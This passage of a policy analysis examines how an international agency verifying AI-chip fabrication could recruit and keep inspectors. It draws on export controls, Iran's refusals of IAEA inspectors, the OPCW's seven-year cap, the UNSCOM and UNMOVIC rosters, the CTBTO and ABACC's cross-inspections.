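China is the harder problem. For certain chipmaking tools and the technology that goes with them, the eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* blocks nearly every exemption when the destination is Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. Only the exemption for the US government's own activities remains. The Commerce Department would therefore have to change this restriction as well as write an exemption for the agency. (Some of the newer chip controls appear not to apply to disclosures inside the United States.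 If so, the Chinese inspector in Arizona might face fewer obstacles than an inspector who discussed American tools with a fab's engineers in Shanghai.)

The US government exemption could temporarily give inspectors access to controlled technology. It allows exports that support an American programme with an international organisation, if the exporter has a government contract and written authorisation. But the US government would decide, item by item, what the inspectors could learn, and China would be unlikely to accept that for long.

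The Commerce Department can also suspend or revoke any exemption without notice. If relations worsened, the United States could use this power to stop Chinese inspectors from learning anything useful at American fabs without formally leaving the treaty. The United States should therefore put the exemption into the law that carries out the treaty, so that ending the exemption would take a vote in Congress.

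American rules apply to fabs in other countries because those fabs use American tools and some of the technology that comes with them. Dutch and Japanese export controls would matter for scanners, and South Korea and Taiwan would need the legal protections for inspectors already described. If an agency dealt only with Washington, Dutch controls could still prevent ASML from answering a question about a scanner's log.

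### Quotas, mixed teams and graded access

The agency could apply nationality quotas to its staff as a whole and exempt process specialists. With roughly the same ratio as the IAEA's safeguards department, two other employees for each inspector, an agency with 72 inspectors would have 216 staff. At the IAEA's share of 16 percent, the five chip countries would get about 35 posts, so all 18 specialists could come from those countries without breaking the quota. Even 35 specialists would fit, since the agency would then have 139 inspectors and about 417 staff, with about 67 posts for the five countries.

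So the specialists need an exemption only if members apply quotas to the inspectorate separately, because a 16 percent quota would then allow only 12 people. A quota for the whole agency would cause less argument than a formal exemption, but it would still leave people from rich countries in most of the best-paid technical jobs. Offering other countries training places and senior management posts would reduce complaints about this but not end them.

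Mixed-nationality teams address a different worry, that inspectors from one country might be too strict or too lenient with a fab. Suppose the agency's 18 specialists include three each from TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, Micron and SMIC, and that each is a citizen of the jurisdiction where the company is based. If nobody inspects a company from their own jurisdiction, and Taiwan and mainland China refuse each other's engineers, 12 of the 18 could enter any given company's fabs. That should be enough to staff mixed teams.

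At SMIC, however, all 12 would be American or South Korean. Even if a team had one of each, Beijing would see two inspectors from the United States and its ally. Adding Dutch or Japanese engineers wouldn't help much. The agency would do better to look for Malaysians, Singaporeans and Indians who have worked for companies such as Intel and Micron, and it should start early because few of them will have experience with the newest processes.

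Mixed-nationality teams do nothing to stop leaks and may make them more likely. If four inspectors come from four countries, four governments each have an inspector they can question about what she saw. The agency could limit the risk by giving each inspector only the records she needs, as in graded access.

Under the American exemption for the IAEA, equipment on a "Sensitive List" can go only to certain friendly countries, and equipment on a "Very Sensitive List" can't go at all. A chip agency could similarly grade access to a fab's records by sensitivity. Any inspector could see the floor plan, the list of scanners and the sealed samples. Only inspectors with no recent tie to a rival could see the wafer accounts. In the logs, inspectors would see only the entries that the program inside the fab had flagged.

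Under the earlier allocation of a team's time, an inspector of any nationality could do about 40 percent of the work (the scanners, building and samples). Work on the logs takes another 35 percent. The agency would want a specialist for the logs more than for any other task, but that is also where the owner would be most reluctant to accept one.

Someone still has to read the flagged entries, and TSMC would worry least about an inspector from a country with no chip company. After a year's training, that inspector could check the entries against a list of known tricks, but would need a specialist's help with any trick not on the list. The specialist might be able to help by suggesting which records to ask for next, without seeing those records.

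## States' right to reject inspectors, and how Iran has used it

A government can refuse to admit many of an agency's inspectors, however well the agency recruits and trains them. A state can reject an IAEA inspector at the designation stage, or accept her and withdraw its acceptance later, which is called de-designation. Iran has used both powers repeatedly. In 2023 it de-designated about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country, and the agency conceded that the rules allowed it.

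### How a state accepts an inspector

The basic rules are older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1961 IAEA document gave states 30 days to answer a proposal for an inspector and let them object at any time afterwards. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, kept both rules.

Suppose a chip agency adopted the same procedure and wanted to send the former Samsung engineer to SMIC's fabs. Under paragraph 85 of the model agreement, the agency's head would send China her name, qualifications, nationality and grade. China would have 30 days to say whether it accepted her. If it did, the agency could designate her, and China would have to give her a visa as quickly as possible. If it refused, the agency would have to propose someone else.

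China wouldn't have to give a reason for rejecting the inspector, and it could object to her years after accepting her, when she already knew its fabs. It could also not reply. That would break the 30-day rule, but paragraph 9 requires the agency to secure the state's consent, so she couldn't inspect there until China agreed.

The model agreement makes one exception, for the first inspections after an agreement takes effect. If the two sides can't complete the designations within 30 days, the agency appoints temporary inspectors. A chip agency would want the same rule, so that fabs didn't stand idle while governments argued over which inspectors to accept.

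Paragraph 9 also contains the only real check on refusals. If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action". The agreement doesn't define how many refusals count as repeated, or what action is appropriate. The same paragraph requires the state to ensure that inspectors can work effectively, so a lawyer could argue that a long run of refusals breaks the agreement even though each one is allowed.

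The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, makes acceptance of inspectors the default. Article 11 of the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), which covers 13 European Union countries, treats an inspector as designated unless Euratom, acting for all 13, rejects her within three months. A single government that objected would therefore first have to persuade Euratom. Once an inspector is designated, each country has a month to issue a multiple-entry visa valid for at least a year.

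Under the protocol, a state can still withdraw its acceptance of an inspector. When President Bush sent the American version to the Senate, the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explained that the United States could do this "as needed".

### Iran's refusals from 2006 to 2019

In requests dating back to 2006, Iran asked the IAEA to withdraw four inspectors. In January 2007, it objected to 38 inspectors whom it had previously accepted, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007). It also turned down ten people whom the agency had proposed to replace inspectors who had left.

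The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran the month before, and Iran's parliament had responded with a motion telling the government to revise its cooperation with the IAEA. Foreign Minister Manouchehr Mottaki defended the refusals as a legal right, according to The New York Sun's *Iran Bars 38 Nuclear Inspectors From Entering*. An unnamed Iranian diplomat instead said that Iran was excluding inspectors who behaved unprofessionally, according to IRNA's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007).

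The second explanation is hard to believe. Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007) reported that the 38 were French, British, German and Canadian nationals. If Iran had judged inspectors on their individual conduct, it is very unlikely that all 38 would have come from just four countries.

Iran's refusal of 38 inspectors left the IAEA with enough others to do its work, according to *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007). IRNA's diplomat said that the IAEA had put forward more than 200 inspectors for Iran, so Iran had refused less than a fifth of them. The IAEA told Iran only that the decision would reduce the agency's flexibility and efficiency.

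In June 2010 Iran objected to just two inspectors, both of whom had recently worked in the country. The IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010) confirmed that Iran's letter of objection arrived on 10 June, ten days after the agency issued a report on Iran. Iran complained that one paragraph of the report contained "false and wrong statements". The agency stood by both the paragraph and the inspectors.

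The two were harder to replace than most of the 38. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)*, Amano described both as very knowledgeable about the nuclear fuel cycle, with long experience in Iran. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), Iran accepted five new inspectors in letters of April and August that year. The agency had a net gain of three inspectors for Iran, but the new ones did not know the plants as the two it lost had.

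By then Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of 44 inspectors in all. The Associated Press (2010) reported that some Western members of the Board thought this might breach the safeguards agreement. That is the argument from paragraph 9, but the Board didn't act on it.

In 2019, Iran refused a single inspector and gave a more specific reason. In late October, an alarm went off as she tried to enter the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iranian officials said a detector had found traces of explosives. They turned her away and cancelled her accreditation. The IAEA disputed Iran's account and objected that Iran had also briefly stopped her from leaving the country. Without an independent test of what the detector found, outsiders can't tell who was right. An agency that lets states reject inspectors for misconduct should expect similar disputes.

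### September 2023

On 16 September 2023, Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing its acceptance of several more inspectors, having removed another shortly before. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, and described them as having "unique knowledge in enrichment technology".

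Iran's foreign ministry presented the removals as a response to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which it said had misused the Board for political purposes. It did not suggest that the inspectors had done anything wrong. A diplomat quoted in press reports at the time said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the group. Grossi did not give the inspectors' nationalities in his statement, and the IAEA treats designations as confidential.

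If the diplomat was right, the choice of nationalities probably explains much of the damage. France and Germany are among the few countries with civilian centrifuge plants (Urenco owns the German one), so a government that excludes French and German inspectors deprives the inspectorate of a good deal of enrichment expertise, whether or not it means to. A chip inspection agency would lose expertise in the same way if a state refused Dutch and Taiwanese engineers.

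Grossi condemned the step as disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. He said that Iran had affected the agency's ability to inspect "in a direct and severe way", a stronger complaint than the agency had made in 2007, when it objected to lost flexibility. The agency still had no power to send the inspectors back.

The Board adopted a resolution on 5 June 2024 calling on Iran to reverse the decision. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation replied the next day that its position "will remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024).

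Grossi tried again in Tehran that November, and on the 14th Iran agreed to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. He welcomed this in his report to the Board. A week after the Tehran meeting, the Board passed a resolution criticising Iran for lack of cooperation. Iran did not accept the four inspectors, and in March 2025 Grossi told the Board that he deeply regretted this. The resolution may be why Iran did not accept them, but Iran had agreed only to consider them, so it might have refused anyway.

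In June 2025 the Board found that Iran was failing to comply with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over undeclared nuclear material and activities. During 18 years of disputes about inspector designation, the Board had criticised Iran's refusals but had never treated them as a violation in themselves.

### Losing access altogether

The events that followed were much worse for the IAEA but had little to do with designation. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

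Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that by November inspectors had visited some facilities but not the bombed ones, such as Fordow and Natanz. At that point Iran was deciding which buildings the IAEA could enter, regardless of who the inspectors were. On 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution on Iran, the Iranian government declared the Cairo agreement over.

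The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped work. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities and one other location in Iran. The agency had just inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but it had no access during the reporting period to the other declared sites, including all four enrichment plants. It could no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium was, including an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

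No rule about individual inspectors would have prevented this, so a planner shouldn't count it among the veto's harms. Iran could have accepted every inspector on the IAEA's list and still refused them entry to Natanz. The earlier removals will matter if inspectors return, because they will have to reconstruct at least a year of missing history at damaged enrichment plants. Unless Iran relents, they will do it without many of the people who knew those plants best.

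### What other treaties allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives states a veto, but makes it harder to use at a critical moment. The OPCW sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors. A state that doesn't object in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list has accepted everyone on it. It can object to an inspector later, with or without a reason, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after it is made. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that team.

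The convention also requires each state to accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation. If refusals leave too few, the Director-General must refer the matter to the organisation's Executive Council. The IAEA's model agreement sets no minimum number of inspectors, and the agency's Board can consider only refusals that the Director General chooses to refer.

New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, limited the right to reject inspectors much more strictly. Each country gave the other a list of up to 300 inspectors. The other could object to someone on the list only on a few personal grounds, such as a criminal case against the inspector or an earlier expulsion. Russia couldn't reject inspectors for their nationality, because everyone on the American list was American.

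That rule depended on reciprocity. If Moscow had invented charges against American inspectors, Washington could have quickly done the same to Russian inspectors. A chip treaty might create the same reciprocity between the United States and China, since both have fabs to inspect. It would work less well for a country such as the Netherlands, which has a lot of lithography technology to protect but few inspectors to send to China.

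Even when a treaty strictly limits objections to individual inspectors, a government can still refuse a visa, a flight or the whole inspection. New START had such limits, but both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions made it difficult for its own inspectors to travel. It suspended its participation in the treaty the following year.

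### Why governments want a veto

The governments most likely to join a chip treaty would insist on a right to reject inspectors, even though Iran's use of that right has damaged its reputation. The United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, didn't have to accept IAEA safeguards. It accepted them voluntarily and kept the right to exclude any site or activity for reasons of national security. Even with that exclusion, the U.S. State Department made a point of telling the Senate that the country could also reject individual inspectors.

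Some inspectors may be working for an intelligence service, as the UN's experience in Iraq showed. A government that discovers this often can't prove it without revealing its own sources, and a right to refuse inspectors without explanation lets it act quietly. If the treaty removed that right, the government would probably demand the right to close sensitive areas instead. That would be worse for the agency, because it can replace a rejected engineer more easily than it can inspect a production line it isn't allowed to see.

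Leaks are another reasonable concern. In June 2010 Iran warned the IAEA that if confidential information reached the media, its first reaction would be to withdraw its acceptance of the inspectors concerned. TSMC would also want an inspector removed if a newspaper published the share of working chips on its newest line a week after her inspection. But many other people see an agency's reports. Removing her without an investigation would punish someone who may not have leaked anything, and it would lead her colleagues to write less down.

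States also have an incentive to misuse a veto by rejecting inspectors who are good at the job. If an engineer spots false rework records in one of a company's fabs, that engineer is the person the company's government will most want to keep out of the next fab. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this kind of rejection from a legitimate objection.

### How many spare inspectors?

If a state refuses a share r of the people an agency proposes, the agency has to propose

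candidates = accepted inspectors needed / (1 − r)

Suppose the agency needs 12 process specialists for a state with many fabs, and the state refuses a third of those proposed. The agency then needs 12 / (1 − 1/3) = 18 candidates, six of them spares. The one-third rate is an assumption that happens to match the share of the core group Iran removed in 2023, so it is probably too high for a friendly government. Nobody outside the IAEA can work out a normal rate, because designations are confidential.

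Eighteen candidates are also enough only on average. If the state refuses each candidate independently with a probability of one-third, the agency has a 61 percent chance of getting its 12 inspectors from 18 candidates. It needs 22 candidates to raise that chance to about 92 percent.

Governments don't refuse people at random, though. Suppose four of the 12 specialists have to know EUV lithography, and the state refuses Dutch, Taiwanese and American engineers, who make up three-quarters of the EUV candidates. It also refuses a third of the candidates for the other eight posts. The agency then needs 16 EUV candidates and 12 others, or 28 in total. These proportions are invented. The table compares this case with simpler ones and rounds up to whole people.

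| Assumption | Candidates needed for 12 accepted specialists |
|---|---|
| No refusals | 12 |
| A quarter refused | 16 |
| A third refused | 18 |
| A sixth recused, then a third of the rest refused | 22 |
| Half refused | 24 |
| Three-quarters of EUV candidates refused, a third of the others | 28 |

The last row is the most worrying. If the agency has only eight EUV specialists, the state will accept two of them, and the agency can't make up the difference by proposing more etching or packaging specialists.

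The spare inspectors can still be used, because a specialist refused by one country can work in another. Someone China refuses can still inspect Intel, for example. The earlier estimates of the candidate pool halved it to allow for governments' objections, which was probably too large a cut because it treated one refusal as a bar everywhere. Before that cut, the pool was 162 people, or 49 with an unpaid two-year waiting period, and most of them would be acceptable somewhere.

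Employing 28 specialists instead of the 18 in the illustrative case would cost about $1.6 million more a year, at the $156,000 that a P-4 specialist would earn with the full recruitment incentive. Governments could afford that, but they might not be able to find 16 willing EUV engineers without a disqualifying conflict of interest.

Losing inspectors who are already working is more disruptive. If the state withdrew its acceptance of four of the agency's 12 specialists, the same proportion as Iran did in 2023, recruiting and training replacements would take 18 months on the central timetable estimated earlier. At 100 field days a year each, the four specialists would have worked 600 days in that time, enough for 120 five-day visits. If the state had already accepted four spares with the same skills, the agency could send them on the next visit.

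A state could also shrink its list without removing anyone by refusing new inspectors, and no single refusal would look dramatic. In 2007 Iran refused the ten proposed replacements as well as the 38. With a seven-year tenure cap and evenly spaced departures, a list of 12 specialists would fall to about seven in three years if the state accepted no new ones.

If the agency proposes only a few inspectors at a time and the state refuses them all on the last permitted day, six rounds of proposals take six months under the 30-day rule and 18 months under the Additional Protocol's three-month rule. To avoid this delay, the agency should propose its whole corps at the start and each training class before it graduates.

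### Limiting the veto

The easiest improvement would be to combine the IAEA's 30-day deadline with the Additional Protocol's rule that silence means acceptance, which is roughly what the Chemical Weapons Convention does. This would stop governments from using delay as a tactic and place almost no burden on honest ones. But it wouldn't have helped against Iran, which stated its refusals openly.

Under the convention, a later objection to an inspector takes effect only after 30 days, and this delay would be more valuable in a fab. If a state objected to an inspector the day after she found 1,000 suspicious wafers, she could still come back and follow them through production. Chipmakers could fairly complain if they had caught her photographing recipes, so the rule would need an exception for misconduct. The agency could then suspend her at once and send a colleague with the same skills.

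Limiting the grounds for refusal would constrain states only weakly, because somebody would have to judge whether a state's reasons were true. Iran gave a reason in 2010 and another in 2019, and each would have fitted a rule that allowed objections for misconduct. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would have vetoes, so neither would be likely to lose a case about its own fabs. The rule might still be worth having to forbid objections based openly on nationality, since a government would at least have to invent a separate reason for rejecting each person.

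A cap on refusals avoids disputes over a state's reasons for refusing. Each state could reject a fixed share of the candidates without explanation, so it could still quietly turn away a suspected spy. If the cap were a quarter, the agency would need to propose 16 candidates to be sure of getting 12 accepted.

The effect of a cap on refusals depends on how the treaty counts them. A cap of 20 percent of all inspectors would have allowed Iran to bar the 38 in 2007, if the IAEA had in fact proposed more than 200. It might also have allowed the 2023 removals, which affected a third of the most experienced group but perhaps only a small part of the whole list. A useful cap would apply separately to each specialty, count later withdrawals of approval together with initial refusals, and cover several years so that the state doesn't get a new allowance each January. Even then, a government could use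 its whole allowance to bar the best people in each specialty, so a cap protects the number of inspectors better than their quality.

Automatic replacement would address inspector quality more directly. A state could remove an experienced lithography specialist only after accepting another with similar experience. Under this rule, Iran could not have offset the loss of two veterans in 2010 by accepting five newcomers. The agency would need spare specialists to offer as replacements. It would also have to publish in advance how it measured experience, or every replacement could start a new dispute.

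A treaty could give the veto to a group of countries, as the European version of the Additional Protocol does. The Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and Ireland could let the European Union decide whether to object to an inspector, since it would be less likely than a single government to act on behalf of one company. Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States, where most of the fabs are, have no obvious equivalent.

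The agency could also make refusals less useful by letting a rejected specialist advise from headquarters, as already suggested for TSMC's former engineers. A state that was hiding something would then gain little by rejecting her, while one that feared for its secrets might accept the arrangement if she never saw the records herself.

A chip agency might have leverage that the IAEA lacks. Iran's enrichment plants kept running after Iran removed the inspectors in 2023. But under a treaty that stopped AI chip production wherever monitoring was missing, as Scher and colleagues propose, a state that refused too many specialists would have to idle its own fabs. The treaty could set a numerical threshold. For example, a country with fewer than 12 accepted specialists could have 90 days to accept more before production stops.

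That threat would make most governments think carefully before rejecting a third of the list. It would also lead them to suspect that a rival was influencing the agency to propose people it knew they would refuse. To answer that suspicion, the agency would have to show that it had offered enough qualified candidates from countries the state had no quarrel with, and there may not be enough such candidates for EUV lithography.

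## Permanent staff, rosters, secondments and paired national teams

If a chip agency employed every process specialist it needed, 18 engineers would have to leave their careers for several years, or 28 if governments refused many of them. To ask less of engineers, the agency could borrow them from governments or companies, or call up trained people for a few weeks a year. The states in the treaty could also send their own inspectors to each other's fabs. Inspectorates for chemical, nuclear and missile agreements have tried all of these arrangements.

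### How the OPCW hires chemical engineers

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, all of them international civil servants, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Some are chemical production technologists, the nearest equivalent to process specialists in any existing inspectorate. They review a plant's documents and calculate mass balances to check that the chemicals that went in match what came out, which is much like reconciling wafers with chips.

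In *Inspector (P-3)*, a notice for jobs starting in August 2026, the OPCW asked technologists for five years of experience in the chemical industry if they had an advanced degree, or seven if they had only a first degree. Running a process, designing plants and assessing their safety all counted. The pay was about $8,727 a month ($105,000 a year), close to what the IAEA offers at the same grade.

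The notice also covered analytical chemists, munitions specialists and health and safety specialists, with separate requirements for each. A chip agency could copy this format to recruit the right mix of specialties in a single intake.

New OPCW inspectors get a two-year contract and can't serve more than seven years in total. The limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services (OPCW 2023). The member states call the OPCW a "non-career organisation" and have repeated this principle in recent decisions without explaining it. Their reasons were probably the same as the IAEA's for its rotation policy. The OPCW has allowed fewer exceptions than the IAEA, so its record is a better test of a cap on service.

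### What the seven-year cap has cost

In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their seven-year tenure, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Roughly a third of the inspectors left that year, and together they had some 245 years of inspection experience. If departures from a staff of 100 were evenly spread, about 14 people would leave each year.

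The OPCW's junior inspectors weren't ready to take over. They had less experience than usual because the OPCW had carried out fewer inspections during the pandemic. Hiring couldn't quickly fix this either. Only 11 new inspectors finished their training in the year to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

Member states had anticipated this problem, and in 2014 they let the Director-General rehire former inspectors for up to three years, which the OPCW called an "exceptional measure". They have renewed the exception four times. The 2024 renewal still describes rehiring as exceptional, but also as a "critical operational requirement". It lets rehired inspectors fill up to a fifth of inspector posts, and only when no other qualified candidate is available. In August 2024, before that renewal, the OPCW's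 *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* advertised team-leader jobs at about $9,962 a month, open only to former OPCW inspectors.

Governments have since loosened the cap for other staff too. In November 2023 they let the Director-General keep up to ten people beyond seven years. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) made as many as 20 posts at a time available to former staff for a second full term, which could bring a person's total service to 14 years. Former staff must normally have been away for at least three years before they return.

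The secretariat said in July 2025 that the cap still made it hard to keep the right balance of technical specialities, and that rehiring had noticeably helped. Managers who want more freedom to hire have a reason to stress the damage, and neither the 2024 decision nor the 2025 update cites an inspection that went wrong because of the cap. The more persuasive evidence is that the governments say they believe in the cap but have voted seven times since 2014 to create or renew exceptions to it.

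A chip agency would be more vulnerable than the OPCW to a year like 2023, because it would hire most of its first inspectors within a few years of each other. It should stagger their contracts and allow rehiring from the start. Rehiring would also bring back inspectors with up-to-date technical knowledge, which is a greater benefit for chips than for chemicals. A lithography engineer who inspected for five years and then worked in a fab for three would return knowing the current generation of technology, though she would have to avoid inspecting that employer's fabs.

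The OPCW's workload is another reason to think that the earlier staffing estimate of 72 people is too low. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2024 (OPCW, 2024), with about 100 inspectors who also had other missions. The illustrative fab corps would make 360 five-day visits with 72 people.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for chemical, biological and missile programmes in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 with almost no staff of its own. Governments lent and paid for nearly everyone, at headquarters as well as in the field. The commission had little choice, since it began without an approved budget and couldn't offer long-term posts.

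UNSCOM started quickly, with its first team in Iraq within two months, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, an account by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced it. Many countries lent their best experts in the early years. At its peak, UNSCOM had about 60 people in New York and 130 in Iraq, two-thirds of whom were inspectors, according to *UN*, an Al Bawaba news article from the time.

As UNSCOM's work dragged on, governments offered it less experienced people on loan. It often couldn't get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, so replacements spent much of their time learning about the site. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain, and the other inspectors had none.

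A chip agency would need to know in month 14 what its inspectors saw in month 2, so it could not tolerate that turnover for long. But the agency would need about 21 months to field its own team, and secondment would be tempting in the meantime because borrowed engineers could start much sooner.

Finding suitable employers to lend semiconductor experts as inspectors would be difficult. The governments that helped UNSCOM had many suitable people in their weapons laboratories and armies, but a company such as TSMC or Intel would usually still be paying a seconded chip engineer and expecting her to return.

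### What is known about the spying

Iraq complained that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence that Iraq's enemies might use to attack it, and temporarily barred American inspectors. UNMOVIC's account describes only a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under American and, to a lesser degree, British influence.

In January 1999 The New York Times reported that, according to American officials, US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. In March The Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence had placed agents and listening equipment in the teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Richard Butler, then head of UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for the United States.

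No public inquiry seems to have tested these reports, so it isn't clear how many people were involved. Inspection and espionage were also hard to separate, because UNSCOM needed governments' intelligence to find weapons that Iraq had hidden, and it listened to Iraqi communications itself for that purpose. But the basic claim that American intelligence used the inspections for its own ends came from American officials, who had no obvious reason to invent it.

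Like Iraq, a fab's managers would be unable to tell an engineer who had come only to check wafers from one who was also working for her government. Even if most secondees were honest, the managers would have a reason to hide things from all of them.

### How UNMOVIC changed the hiring

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under the organisational plan in United Nations (2000), the UN would employ most of the staff, and Article 100 of its Charter would forbid them to take instructions from any government. The commission could use government-paid experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. Governments could give the commission intelligence, and the official who received it could ask them questions, but the commission would pass no intelligence back.

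UNMOVIC also recruited people without going through their governments. In October 2002 a British minister, Mike O'Brien, told Parliament that seven British nationals were working for it full-time "as far as we are aware", and that the commission didn't have to tell the government whom it hired (Hansard, 2002).

UNMOVIC kept a small headquarters staff and trained a roster of specialists, who kept their ordinary jobs until it called them up on short-term UN contracts. Devenport (2000), in *Arms Inspectors Ready for Business*, reported that the first course lasted a month and trained 44 people from 19 countries. The roster later included people from more than 50 countries, and at some point after March 2003 it had more than 300 experts, according to the wiki SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*.

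The roster helped most with rare skills. UNMOVIC found that chemical process engineers, fermenter experts and missile engineers with the right background were scarce, and that very few countries had people who had produced chemical or biological agents in bulk. With a roster, the commission could look for particular kinds of experts without finding a permanent job for each one. Experts in EUV lithography are also scarce and found in very few countries.

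UNMOVIC still ran short of experienced people. In late 2002 and early 2003, it needed the same few veterans to lead teams in Iraq and write reports in New York, and the two divisions competed for them. New roster members couldn't take their place because they were trained but had done very few inspections. UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate needs a core of experienced permanent staff, and that people underestimate how long it takes to build institutional knowledge.

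UNMOVIC's experience is good evidence that an agency can recruit and train a roster, but it hardly shows that states would willingly accept one. The Security Council imposed the inspections, so Iraq had no say in who came, and UNMOVIC itself thought its powers were unlikely to be a model for later inspectorates. Its record is also short. It had two years to train people because Iraq wouldn't let it in, and then it inspected for less than four months before the war.

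### A roster that has never inspected

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, but the organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, has trained inspectors since the late 1990s to search an area of land for signs of a nuclear explosion. Unlike the IAEA and the OPCW, the CTBTO has no standing inspectorate and relies on experts from its member states, as the CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors* explains.

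The CTBTO has about 170 "surrogate inspectors", according to its *On-Site Inspection Training*. They stay on the roster as long as they are fit, keep their skills current and retain the approval of the government that nominated them. In 2019 the organisation was training 70 scientists from 44 countries in a three-year cycle, according to InDepthNews' *How to Search a 1000 km2 Area to Look for Evidence* (2019). During the pandemic it moved training online, and a Chilean member of the roster told the CTBTO that this was useful but "not the same as being in the field".

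An inspection would use up to 40 people, so the CTBTO has about four people for every place. It hasn't been able to find out how many would come when called, because no inspection can happen until the treaty takes effect. The nearest substitute for a real call-up is a large exercise, and Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* said around 250 people would take part in the next one.

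A chip agency should not copy the rule on government approval, because it would give every specialist's own government a veto on top of the one held by the state she was inspecting. The South Korean government, for example, could remove a Samsung engineer from the roster after she embarrassed Samsung. UNMOVIC's direct recruitment is safer, although China could still refuse to let an engineer leave the country.

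The other difference is how often the agency would call. An employer might release a geologist for a suspected nuclear test, which could happen once in a decade, but fab visits would happen every month. The number of people needed is

roster members = specialist days a year / days each member can give

The illustrative case requires 1,800 specialist days a year. The agency would need 180 roster members if each gave 10 days a year (two visits), or 90 if each gave 20. It would need only 18 full-time specialists if each spent 100 days a year in the field.

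### Loans the IAEA accepts

The IAEA still borrows staff, but in a way that avoids most of the problems UNSCOM had. Governments pay for cost-free experts, who generally work on equipment, software and analysis at headquarters rather than as inspectors. According to the IAEA, the states that have agreed to fund its junior professional officers include the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. Rival states therefore seem comfortable with staff on loan from each other when those staff are junior.

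The junior scheme would be of limited use to a chip agency. Its recruits would be too inexperienced to work as process specialists, but some could become good analysts of factory data.

Cost-free experts would be more valuable. An ASML engineer on loan for a year could help write the programs that search scanner logs, or plant false records in the simulated fab used for training, without entering a customer's building. The agency would have to assume that she might tell ASML how the programs worked, and that ASML might tell its customers, so it could have its own staff write the final versions after she left.

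### Argentina and Brazil

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has Brazilians inspect Argentina's nuclear plants and Argentines inspect Brazil's. Unlike UNMOVIC, it does not try to find inspectors without national loyalties. ABACC says this cross-inspection keeps the results impartial.

ABACC says it has 98 inspectors, who carried out 119 inspections in 2025 and covered 75 facilities. The number of inspections was similar in 2009, when Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentine sites and Argentines made 60 to Brazilian ones, according to IPS.

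The national nuclear authorities supply ABACC's inspectors, most of whom have other jobs. Assuming each inspection takes two people, an inspector goes on between two and three a year. ABACC is therefore a roster as well as a system of paired teams, and it has been able to keep that roster working for 35 years because the inspectors' employers are public bodies that want the system to continue. A chipmaker would have no such reason to release an engineer.

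New inspectors need little training because they already know the industry. Ten Argentines took the five-day general safeguards course in Buenos Aires in October 2026. There are also specialised courses, according to ABACC's *Our Work*, including one that ABACC and IAEA inspectors take together, with field exercises on Brazil's enrichment plants.

Brazil covered the centrifuges at its Resende plant with panels to protect secrets from these inspectors, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA for months over how much inspectors could see. Argentina tolerated the panels, so crossed inspection evidently doesn't require either country to show the other everything.

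Two things supported ABACC from the beginning. The IAEA inspects alongside it, which reassures other countries that Argentina and Brazil haven't agreed to overlook each other's cheating. Experts from both countries had also visited and consulted each other for years before ABACC existed, and they designed much of its inspection system, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That history makes ABACC hard to copy quickly.

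### Could the United States and China inspect each other?

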